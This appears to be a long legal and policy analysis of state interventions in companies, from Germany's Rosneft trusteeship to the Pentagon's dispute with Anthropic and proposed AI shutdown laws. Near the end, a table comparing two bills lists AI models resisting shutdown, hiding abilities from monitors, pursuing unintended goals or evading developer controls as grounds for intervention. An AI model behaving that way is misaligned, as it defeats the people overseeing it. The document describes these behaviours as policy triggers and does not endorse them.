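On April 4 the ministry appointed the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy and telecommunications networks, as the company's trustee. The order, translated in Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?*, transferred the shareholders' voting rights to the agency and allowed it to replace the managers or give them instructions. The ministry first relied on foreign trade law. In June it switched to section 17 of the Energy Security Act, according to the agency's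 own account, *Fiduciary for Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE)*.

Russia retaliated in May by banning dealings with Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries. The company lost its Russian gas and had to buy replacements at much higher prices to supply its customers. The German government lent it up to €9.8 billion in June and raised the limit to €13.8 billion in November, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures.

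The loans did not remove the threat of insolvency for the company, by then renamed SEFE. In November, BMWK (2022) announced that it was taking SEFE into federal ownership. The Energy Security Act lets the ministry reduce the capital of a company in trusteeship and issue new shares that only the state may buy. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that Gazprom would lose its investment and Germany would put in €225 million as the sole shareholder. The act requires compensation based on the company's market value, but a company with more debts than assets may have no market value. Gazprom also had weak grounds to complain about SEFE's losses, since they came largely from a gas cutoff by Russia, which controlled Gazprom.

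SEFE has since recovered. SEFE (2026) reported that it had repaid almost €1 billion of state aid since 2024, and UNITED24 Media reports that the company plans to raise up to €2 billion from investors. European Union rules require Germany to sell most of its stake by the end of 2028.

### Rosneft Deutschland

The Russian oil company Rosneft held about 12 percent of Germany's refining capacity through two subsidiaries. Together, the subsidiaries owned most of the PCK refinery in Schwedt, which supplies northeastern Germany and Berlin's airport. In March 2022 the larger subsidiary asked the economy ministry for help because banks and other partners were refusing to deal with it even where sanctions allowed it. The ministry wrote a letter to reassure these partners, but declined to write a second one and began to consider trusteeship.

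In August the ministry learned that Rosneft might be trying to withdraw cash from its German subsidiary. The later court judgment, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2023), describes reports that Rosneft wanted the subsidiary to pay for oil up to six months in advance. At about €300 million a month, six months of payments would have used up the subsidiary's entire €1.8 billion in cash. On September 14 the ministry imposed a trusteeship without first hearing the owners.

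The Federal Network Agency could cast Rosneft's votes, appoint and dismiss managers, give them orders and block any disposal of the companies' assets. It could not sell Rosneft's shares. It could transfer the companies' assets only to preserve their value. A later amendment, section 17b, allows other transfers if the energy supply depends on them and the state pays market value. The companies had to pay for the trusteeship.

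Section 17 of the *EnSiG* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2025) also limits owners' claims to compensation. Owners can receive money only if the order restricts their property more than the German constitution allows without compensation. They must also be able to rely on the constitutional right to property, which is doubtful for a company controlled by a foreign state. They can apply only in the month after the trusteeship ends, so each extension postponed any payment.

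### The 2023 ruling

Rosneft's companies sued, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order on March 14, 2023. The judges rejected the ministry's claim that its talks with the subsidiary's staff had given the owners a proper hearing. But they held that the ministry could act without one, because even a short delay might have let Rosneft empty the companies' accounts.

According to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's press release, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023), the court also considered a fairly low probability of disruption enough to justify the order, because homes, ambulances and fire engines depended on the fuel. It judged the order by what the ministry knew in September 2022.

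The judges held that Germany owed no compensation. Rosneft still owned its shares and the business that produced its returns, so the judges treated the trusteeship as a limit on property rather than an expropriation. Given the ruling on the Pewee coal mine, an American court might well have disagreed.

The German court ruled that the order did not breach a 1989 investment treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union, and stressed that the order lasted six months. That reasoning became less convincing as the ministry kept extending the trusteeship.

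### Six renewals and an order without an end date

The ministry extended the six-month order six times, the last time until March 10, 2026. For each extension it had to show that the danger still existed, and the owners could challenge each new decision. They sued over the first extension too, and in December 2023 the court ordered the government to hand over passages it had blacked out in two expert reports on how well other supplies could replace fuel from Schwedt. According to Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Vorlage geschwärzter Unterlagen* (2023), the legal conditions for the trusteeship would probably not be met if other supplies could easily replace that fuel.

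But the danger was likely to last while Rosneft remained the owner. *Germany* (2025), from the Warsaw research center OSW, reports that many contracts let the refineries' partners leave if Rosneft regained control. The government could therefore cite the same risk every six months.

Rosneft had promised to sell by the end of February 2026. Earlier talks with Qatari and Kazakh buyers had failed, and OSW concluded that the company was stalling. Germany could legally have expropriated the shares, but feared multi-billion-euro claims and reprisals against German companies in Russia. Russia could also have stopped the Kazakh oil that reaches Schwedt by pipeline. According to the headline of MOZ's 2026 interview *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt*, Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament, thinks with hindsight that Germany should have expropriated Rosneft at once.

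In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and exempted its German subsidiaries only until April 29, 2026. OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions* (2026) reports that some contractors refused to sign agreements that ran past that date. In response, Germany rushed through a new law, and on February 27, 2026, the ministry replaced the six-month order with one that has no end date. A week later the United States issued an open-ended exemption.

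The Bundesnetzagentur has the same powers as before, and Rosneft still cannot give instructions to its German subsidiaries. The trusteeship will end if the EU lifts its ban on dealing with the companies, according to the agency's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026). A change in American policy would not end it. When President Trump temporarily lifted sanctions on Russian fuel in October 2026, Germany said it would keep its own, according to The Moscow Times' *Germany Sticks to Russia Sanctions After Trump Diesel Announcement* (2026).

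Suppliers now have more certainty, but the ministry no longer has to justify its control every six months. Rosneft sued over the new order. That case was on hold in October, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

### Buying Uniper

Uniper, Germany's largest importer of Russian gas, lost its Russian supplies and ran up huge losses buying gas elsewhere. Its main owner was Fortum, an energy company controlled by the Finnish state. In September 2022 Germany agreed to buy Fortum's shares for €1.70 each, or about €500 million, and to put billions more into Uniper by buying new shares. The purchases gave Germany about 99 percent of the company.

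Fortum wanted to leave Uniper and Germany trusted it, so a trusteeship would have served no purpose. Buying Uniper settled the price and the ownership at once, which Germany has still not managed with Rosneft, but it cost far more at the start. Under EU rules, Germany must cut its stake in the company to no more than 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028. *Berlin Kicks Off Uniper Sale as It Eyes Utility Mega-Deal* (Brendel and Henning, 2026) reports that Germany began looking for buyers in May 2026 and had also considered merging Uniper with SEFE.

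In April 2023 President Putin retaliated by putting Uniper's Russian power company and Fortum's Russian business under temporary state management, much as Germany had done with the Rosneft subsidiaries.

### Two Dutch interventions at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that often cost only a few cents and go into car lights, locks and airbags. It belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

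On September 30, 2025, Dutch economy minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no government had used before. For a year, the order allowed him to block or reverse decisions that threatened Nexperia's future in Europe or the supply of its chips. The company needed permission to move parts of the business or replace its managers, but ordinary production could continue. Karremans said he feared that Zhang was moving European technology and production to China.

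The next day, a court suspended Zhang in a separate case. Several of Nexperia's European executives had complained to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. They said Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he controlled. On October 7 the court confirmed the suspension, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote and put almost all of Nexperia's shares under a lawyer's management. It found good reason to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

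The minister's order gave him a veto, while the court's measures worked much like a trusteeship and took away the owner's votes.

The United States also wanted changes at Nexperia. It had restricted exports to Wingtech since December 2024, and on September 29, 2025, it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

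### China's export ban

On October 4 China banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products made in China. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70 percent of its output to China, mainly to a plant in Dongguan, for cutting, packaging and testing. The ban therefore kept chips designed and largely made in Europe from leaving China.

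Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test a substitute before they can use it. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the shortage would reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion.

Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations also began to split. The Chinese unit told employees that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. In late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, saying the plant was not keeping to its payment terms.

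President Trump met President Xi Jinping on October 30. The United States agreed to suspend its new ownership rule for a year, and in early November China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 as what he called a gesture of goodwill. Exports had already resumed by then, so the suspension did not end China's ban, although it may have made a new one less likely.

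Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia when the government suspended its order, because the Enterprise Chamber's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended.

### Lawsuits in two countries

By September 2026, Wingtech was suing Nexperia and others in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.12 billion), claiming damages for their part in carrying out the Dutch measures or helping to enforce them, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Nexperia could hardly have disobeyed a Dutch minister or court, but obeying exposed it to a claim in China.

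A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets before any trial, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations. The claim is plausible because the Dutch headquarters had already lost practical control of its main Chinese plant.

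Nexperia then sought $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units. It alleged that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejected the allegations and the claim for damages (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and related parties to withdraw some of their claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if they refused. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The maximum penalty was less than a third of the damages Wingtech wanted, so a company confident of winning in China might risk paying it. But Wingtech also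 had a lot to lose in the Netherlands, where the court still controlled its shares in Nexperia. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's stock had lost more than 70 percent of its value that year.

The court-appointed officials began asking whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials denied planning to divide the company, while Wingtech said the officials themselves had proposed separating the Chinese operations.

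### British Steel

British Steel also had a Chinese owner, Jingye, which had bought it out of insolvency in 2020. In early 2025 Jingye said the company was losing about £700,000 a day. Talks about government aid failed, and Jingye stopped ordering enough raw materials for the two blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, the last in Britain. Cooling a blast furnace without preparation can permanently damage it, so the government had little time to act.

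Parliament interrupted its Easter break to pass the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on Saturday, April 12. The act lets ministers tell a steel company how to use its plant. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site by force and take over the work. Disobedience is also punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers may create a compensation scheme, but the act does not set a formula. The act has no expiry date, whereas the German law originally had a six-month limit. Unlike Truman in the steel dispute, the British government sought legislation before intervening.

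The government bought coal and iron ore and kept both furnaces running. By the end of 2025, it had spent more than £200 million on British Steel, which Jingye still owned. Taxpayers were funding the business for an owner they did not want, and they might later have to pay for any gain in its value. China criticized Britain's treatment of Jingye but did not impose anything like the Nexperia export ban.

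### When part of a company lies abroad

Britain had the furnaces, the workers and a nearby port within its territory, and it could buy raw materials from many countries. The Netherlands controlled only Nexperia's headquarters. The Dutch order could stop Zhang from moving a European factory, but it could not make managers in Dongguan ship chips. Although the Dutch parent formally owned the Chinese operations, their managers followed Chinese law and the owner in China.

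It also matters how easily a substitute can be found. Schwedt lost its Russian crude at the start of 2023, but oil arriving through German and Polish ports and by pipeline from Kazakhstan kept it running. OSW reports that the refinery was using just over 80 percent of its capacity in 2025. Nexperia could not replace most of its packaging capacity in a few weeks, which gave China much more leverage over Nexperia's customers.

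The Dutch may have been right to intervene in Nexperia despite the dispute. If Zhang was about to move the European technology and equipment to China, leaving the company alone might have caused a permanent loss instead of a temporary shortage. Control of the European factories also gave the Dutch side some leverage, since the Dongguan plant needed their wafers. But using that leverage meant reducing supply even further, and both sides' decisions hurt companies such as Honda.

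The Dutch government might have reduced the damage by helping carmakers build up stocks before it acted. It did not announce its order until October 12, more than a week after China's ban. But an earlier warning could have given Zhang time to move whatever the government wanted to protect. The same risk led Germany to take control of Rosneft's subsidiaries without a hearing.

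## Federal shareholdings and the dispute with Anthropic, 2025–2026

On August 22, 2025, about five weeks before the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, President Trump announced that the United States had taken a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Intel's board had agreed to the deal. Over the following year the administration acquired shares in many other companies, also by agreement, in return for money or permission they wanted. When the AI developer Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government threatened to compel it to supply its models, then excluded them from military systems.

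### Turning Intel's grants into shares

The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department pay companies to build chip factories in the United States. The Biden administration had awarded Intel nearly $8 billion under the act, and the Defense Department had awarded it another $3 billion. But Intel repeatedly delayed a factory in Ohio and planned layoffs in Oregon and Arizona. If it broke its commitments, the government could try to recover the money.

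The Trump administration took shares in Intel instead. According to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals*, it paid with $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program for making military chips. The total of $8.9 billion bought about 10% of Intel, which implies a value of about $90 billion for the whole company.

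The government had already promised Intel this money, but Harrell points out that in return for the shares, the Commerce Department paid it sooner and released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from its obligations under the CHIPS grant. The government gave up Intel's commitment to build factories and got a share of the company's future profits. Harrell thinks this went against the spirit of the CHIPS Act, though probably not its wording.

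Biden's officials had not asked chipmakers for shares, partly because most would have turned down the grants and kept building in Asia. They did require companies receiving more than $150 million to share unexpectedly high returns with the government. Intel's board probably agreed to give the government shares in 2025 partly because the company was in a much weaker position by then.

### Minerals, steel and rocket motors

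A month before the Intel deal, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials. The company owns the only American mine for rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The package included a $400 million equity investment, according to Mason, Sainz and colleagues in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output and agreed to buy magnets from it.

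The government invested mainly to reduce US dependence on China for rare earths. The United States imports 72 percent of its rare earths from China, which controls over 90 percent of the world's refining, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, said in Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that the United States was "on the verge of an economic shutdown" when China restricted magnet exports in 2025. Litinsky had an interest in defending the deal, but the Nexperia dispute soon showed how quickly a Chinese export ban could stop car factories.

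That is a good argument for supporting MP Materials but a weaker one for owning part of it, because the guaranteed price and the purchase agreement already protected the company against cheap Chinese competition. The shares mainly let taxpayers profit if the support works.

The government gained control rights over US Steel by using its power to refuse a sale. Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company only after the government received a golden share. Harrell reports that this share gives the government a permanent say in certain decisions, such as moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investments or relocating jobs.

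| Company | What the government received | What the company received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | $8.9 billion, with fewer obligations |
| MP Materials | 15%, including warrants | $400 million, a price guarantee and a buyer for its magnets |
| US Steel | A golden share | Permission for its sale to Nippon Steel |
| Lithium Americas | 5%, as warrants | A delay in paying $182 million on a federal loan |
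| L3Harris's missile business | Preferred stock it can convert into common shares | $1 billion, under preliminary terms |

*Sources: Harrell; Financier Worldwide; Mason and colleagues; Department of War.*

The L3Harris deal, announced in January 2026, extended the policy from raw materials to weapons. L3Harris makes rocket motors for missiles and planned to turn that business into a separate firm. By June the administration had taken or announced stakes in more than 20 private companies, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the policy.

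A government that owns part of one supplier may be tempted to favor it over the others. Breaking Defense reports that a Senate hearing raised the question of how other American companies could compete with one that had received so much Pentagon money. The Senate Armed Services Committee saw a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption", according to the Cato Institute's *Get Aligned or Get Left Behind*. The committee also complained that the Pentagon had not been open with Congress about its investments.

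### Did Congress authorize the stakes?

In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) writes that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its shareholdings. He considers the most likely candidates, Title III of the Defense Production Act and the law behind a Pentagon program for supporting defense suppliers, and argues that neither clearly covers buying shares.

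Title III allows the president to buy "an industrial resource or a critical technology item" and to pay for "the development of production capabilities". It does not mention ownership. In 2025 a Senate proposal would have expressly allowed the Pentagon to fund equity stakes, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Forging a Modern Strategic Production Base* (2025). Its drafters may have thought the Pentagon lacked that power, or only wanted to remove doubt. Congress has expressly granted the power to other agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* cites the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in development projects, and the Small Business Administration.

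The best defense is that buying shares is one way to pay for production. A mining company can build a factory with money from a share sale as easily as with a grant, and Title III does not specify what the government may ask for in return. The act also lets the president use Title III "without regard to the limitations of existing law", although Congress must still provide the money. The Pentagon used this clause to avoid rules on competitive contracts and accounting in the MP Materials deal, as EHN's *Trump administration bypasses contracting laws in $3.5 billion rare earth minerals deal* reports.

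But the clause removes restrictions found in other laws without adding a new power to Title III. The argument about production fits MP Materials fairly well, because the company was expanding its capacity, but it would also justify a stake in almost any company that received a grant. In the AIG case, Judge Wheeler refused to read a general lending law as permission to demand shares, though the appeals court later threw out that ruling without deciding the point. Press probably has the better reading of the statute, but a court could reasonably disagree about a deal as closely tied to new production as the one with MP Materials.

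The US Steel arrangement is easier for the government to defend. The law on foreign takeovers lets officials "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions that reduce a risk to national security, and the companies could have abandoned the sale. For Intel, the Commerce Department could rely on its power to make grants and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. In 2022 the Senate did not adopt a proposal to require chipmakers to give the government shares or warrants, but that did not forbid the government from taking them.

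Another law, the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, allows an agency to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if Congress has authorized it. Harrell sees this mainly as a possible limit on majority stakes, and a 9.9 percent stake in Intel does not make the company a government agency.

In 2026, Congress considered bills that would settle part of the question. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would restrict the use of the act's resources for share purchases that bring the government's holding to 15 percent, according to *DPA Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026). The Senate committee's defense bill would expressly let a Pentagon lending office buy shares and create an account for investments of up to $500 million, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026). Either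 bill could strengthen the legal basis for future deals even while restricting them, because a limit on share purchases implies that smaller purchases are allowed.

### Who could sue

Although the companies have the clearest right to sue, they have the least reason to do so. Intel, for example, received billions of dollars from the government. Intel's consent to the deal might not prevent a claim, however, since the shipping company that recovered its $20,000 in 1960 had also agreed to pay.

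Nvidia and AMD, two other chipmakers, have made a deal that closely resembles the shipping company's. CSIS reports that they give the government part of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for permission to make them. The companies could argue that a power to refuse exports does not include a power to charge for them. A company normally has six years to sue the federal government for money, so it could wait until a different administration was in office.

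Shareholders would have more trouble suing, because under the AIG ruling the company's directors normally decide whether to bring such claims. A competitor could try to show that it had lost business because of a stake, but would have to prove a specific injury. Taxpayers generally cannot sue just because they think the government spent money unlawfully. Harrell expects someone to sue eventually if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts and permits, because some companies will refuse and lose business.

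### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic did refuse the government, which wanted different contract terms from it rather than shares. The company had sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon at first accepted these limits, and Anthropic relaxed some of its other rules for national security work. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

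On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Hegseth's central point was that a supplier's rules should not interfere with military operations. Under the new language, the law would determine what the armed forces could do with the software they bought, whereas Anthropic's contract gave a private company a say. Under that contract, commanders might also have to guess whether a legal and urgent use was a breach. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon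 Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work, so the demand was not impossible for the industry to meet.

Few laws governed these uses, so a promise to allow only lawful ones gave Anthropic little reassurance. Rozenshtein argues that the dispute arose because Congress had not set substantive rules for military AI. He thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable if Congress had passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that neither the company nor the Pentagon should write them.

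### Changing the contract or changing the model

Rozenshtein distinguishes two orders the Pentagon might have given Anthropic. One would have required the company to supply the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, and the other would have required it to retrain Claude to remove the safety limits in the model itself.

Rozenshtein thought an order to drop the contract terms was more likely. The government could argue that the product's capabilities and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) would stay the same and that only the conditions of sale would change. The Commerce Department could then set aside Anthropic's right to insist on its regular terms. The government could also use the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary for national defense.

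Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells. It did not offer anyone Claude without them, so the government would be demanding a new product, which the act does not clearly allow. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language on allocation arguably favors the government, though he agrees with another analyst, Charlie Bullock, that neither side has an easy case.

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best answer is that the Defense Production Act defines services to include developing a critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests, saying the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. But the FBI relied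 on a law that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in other laws, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies to act.

If a company expresses its values through how it trains a model, an order to retrain the model without those values might also violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has recognized that some algorithmic decisions about what to show people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. A court could also treat a model used inside a weapons system as a tool rather than as speech.

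The two demands might be hard to separate in practice. If Claude's training makes it refuse a task, a contract that allows the task will not make it comply, so the Pentagon could win the easier legal argument and still have to win the harder one to get what it wanted.

### From compulsion to exclusion

Anthropic rejected the demand on February 26. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to compel the company. On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

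Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were in tension, since an order under the Defense Production Act would treat Claude as essential to national defense, while the designation treats it as a danger. The positions are not completely contradictory, because a military that depends on a supplier has good reason to worry about what the supplier might do. The Pentagon also allowed up to 180 days to stop using Claude, which suggests that it could not easily do so at once. But the government would have had trouble defending both orders at the same time.

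Excluding Anthropic meant the government did not have to argue about whether the act covers new products, run any part of the company, or pay to use its property. Like the gold mine owners in 1942, Anthropic lost business without the government taking possession of its assets, so a claim for just compensation would probably be weak.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. The federal district court for Northern California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

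On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government in the challenge to the Pentagon's designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems created a security risk covered by the act. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

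This reasoning addresses a real problem with software that a supplier can keep changing. A manufacturer cannot easily alter a tank after selling it, but an AI developer may be able to change how its model behaves during an operation. However, any AI developer that updates its models has a similar ability, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government's case therefore depends heavily on Anthropic having said it would not allow some military uses.

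That is also why the company sees the designation as punishment. On October 13 it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the one in California.

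The government can reply that a supplier can disrupt an operation without bad motives, and that a customer may choose not to depend on it. That would easily justify ending Anthropic's contract. The designation goes further because it also covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. This may be necessary if the same danger exists there, but it also increases what a company loses by refusing the Pentagon. In *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association expressed concern about the ruling.

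The two courts' conclusions can both be true, because an official can have enough evidence to call a company a security risk and still act mainly to punish it for what it said. The courts also considered separate designations made under different laws, so Anthropic's victory in California did not remove the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

On November 20 the D.C. Circuit's ruling still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases. These cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but not how often it left similar rulings alone.

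### Reviewing models before release

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which led to a framework for government review of advanced AI models before their release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

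Security is a reasonable argument for such a review. Officials could learn before a model is released whether it helps people attack computer networks, and they might want to keep their tests secret so that developers cannot train models just to pass them. That argument does not explain why the government would also keep secret which models need review.

The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether "licensing" is a fair description. A licensing law would normally say who needs a license, on what grounds officials can refuse one and how a company can appeal. If companies take part only to stay on good terms with the government, there may be no formal decision for them to challenge. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had called President Biden's order requiring AI developers to report on their training and safety tests "overreach", but that order was public.

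## Whether a government could take over an AI developer in an emergency

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its systems in 2026 but did not try to run the company. Running an AI developer would be much harder, partly because other companies own much of what it needs. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A government that took over the company would get the use of that equipment but would also have to pay for it.

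### What the government would have to control

| | Who has it | What reaches it today | What would need a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Often cloud companies and landlords | Priority and allocation orders | A general power of seizure |
| Model weights | The developer | A priority order to supply the model's services | Compulsory handover of a copy |
| Staff | Nobody; they can quit | Pay, visas and security clearances | Probably nothing would reach them fully |
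| Voting shares | Founders, trustees and investors | Purchase by agreement, if Congress has supplied the money | Compulsory purchase |

Priority orders cover data centers fairly well, because the rating on an order placed with an AI developer should also bind the cloud companies that the developer rents from.

The government could take a copy of a model's weights and leave the company its own, which it couldn't do with a mine or a ventilator. But the blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, expects such a model to fall behind its best competitors within about three months. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI lab, thinks the knowledge needed to build the next model is mostly in the researchers' heads.

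### War

In a war, the government would probably start with priority orders under the Defense Production Act, if Congress had kept that power in force. An order for more use of an existing model would be fairly easy to defend. An order to retrain a model would raise the same questions as the dispute with Anthropic.

If a developer failed to fill government orders, the president could try to seize its facilities under the Selective Service Act. But Congress wrote that law in 1948 with factories in mind. A court would have to decide whether the law covers a model that customers use over the internet. The court might also have to decide whether the president could seize a data center from a cloud company that had not refused an order.

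The government would need a new law to take over a developer that was filling its orders. Without one, the developer could ask a court for an injunction, as the steel companies did in 1952. The 1917 railroad takeover is the best precedent for a long war, because Congress had authorized it in advance and the government wanted to run many companies as one system. The government might similarly want to pool several developers' computers.

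The railroads' rent formula, based on three years' average income, would underpay a fast-growing AI developer. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a company's income had grown that fast in every quarter for three years, its average quarterly income would be only about 27 percent of the latest figure. Congress would need a shorter base period or a generous exception for unusual cases.

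### A dangerous model

In mid-2026, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which it considered dangerous, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Officials believed the model's safeguards could be bypassed, and Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. It was unclear who had the authority to settle the disagreement.

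If a developer refused to cooperate, officials would have little legal authority to shut down its model. The Defense Production Act's controls on the civilian market are meant for scarce materials, and a dangerous model is not scarce. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a foreign interest in the property. Congress would therefore probably have to grant any firm power to shut down an American company's model. The best precedent for such a shutdown is the 1942 order that closed the gold mines, which suggests that the government might not have to pay the model's owner.

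One of two proposals to create such a power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after an incident. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident days before the bill's introduction.

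Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress that fall. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's conditions for blocking a model. A judge in Washington would decide whether the government had met those conditions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

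| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security | A judge |
| Timing | After an incident | Before the harm, if it is foreseeable and imminent |
| Human harm | At least 10 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Economic harm | At least $100 million | More than $1 billion |
| Cause of the harm | Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls |
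| Grounds that require no harm | Resisting shutdown, hiding abilities from monitors, pursuing unintended goals | An imminent risk of the harm above |

*Sources: U.S. House of Representatives; Bot Mutiny; The News International.*

Suppose testers find that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The House bill would not let the secretary stop its release, because no incident has occurred and the bill excludes what happens during structured testing. Anthropic's draft could apply if the danger were imminent. It would require independent evaluators to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

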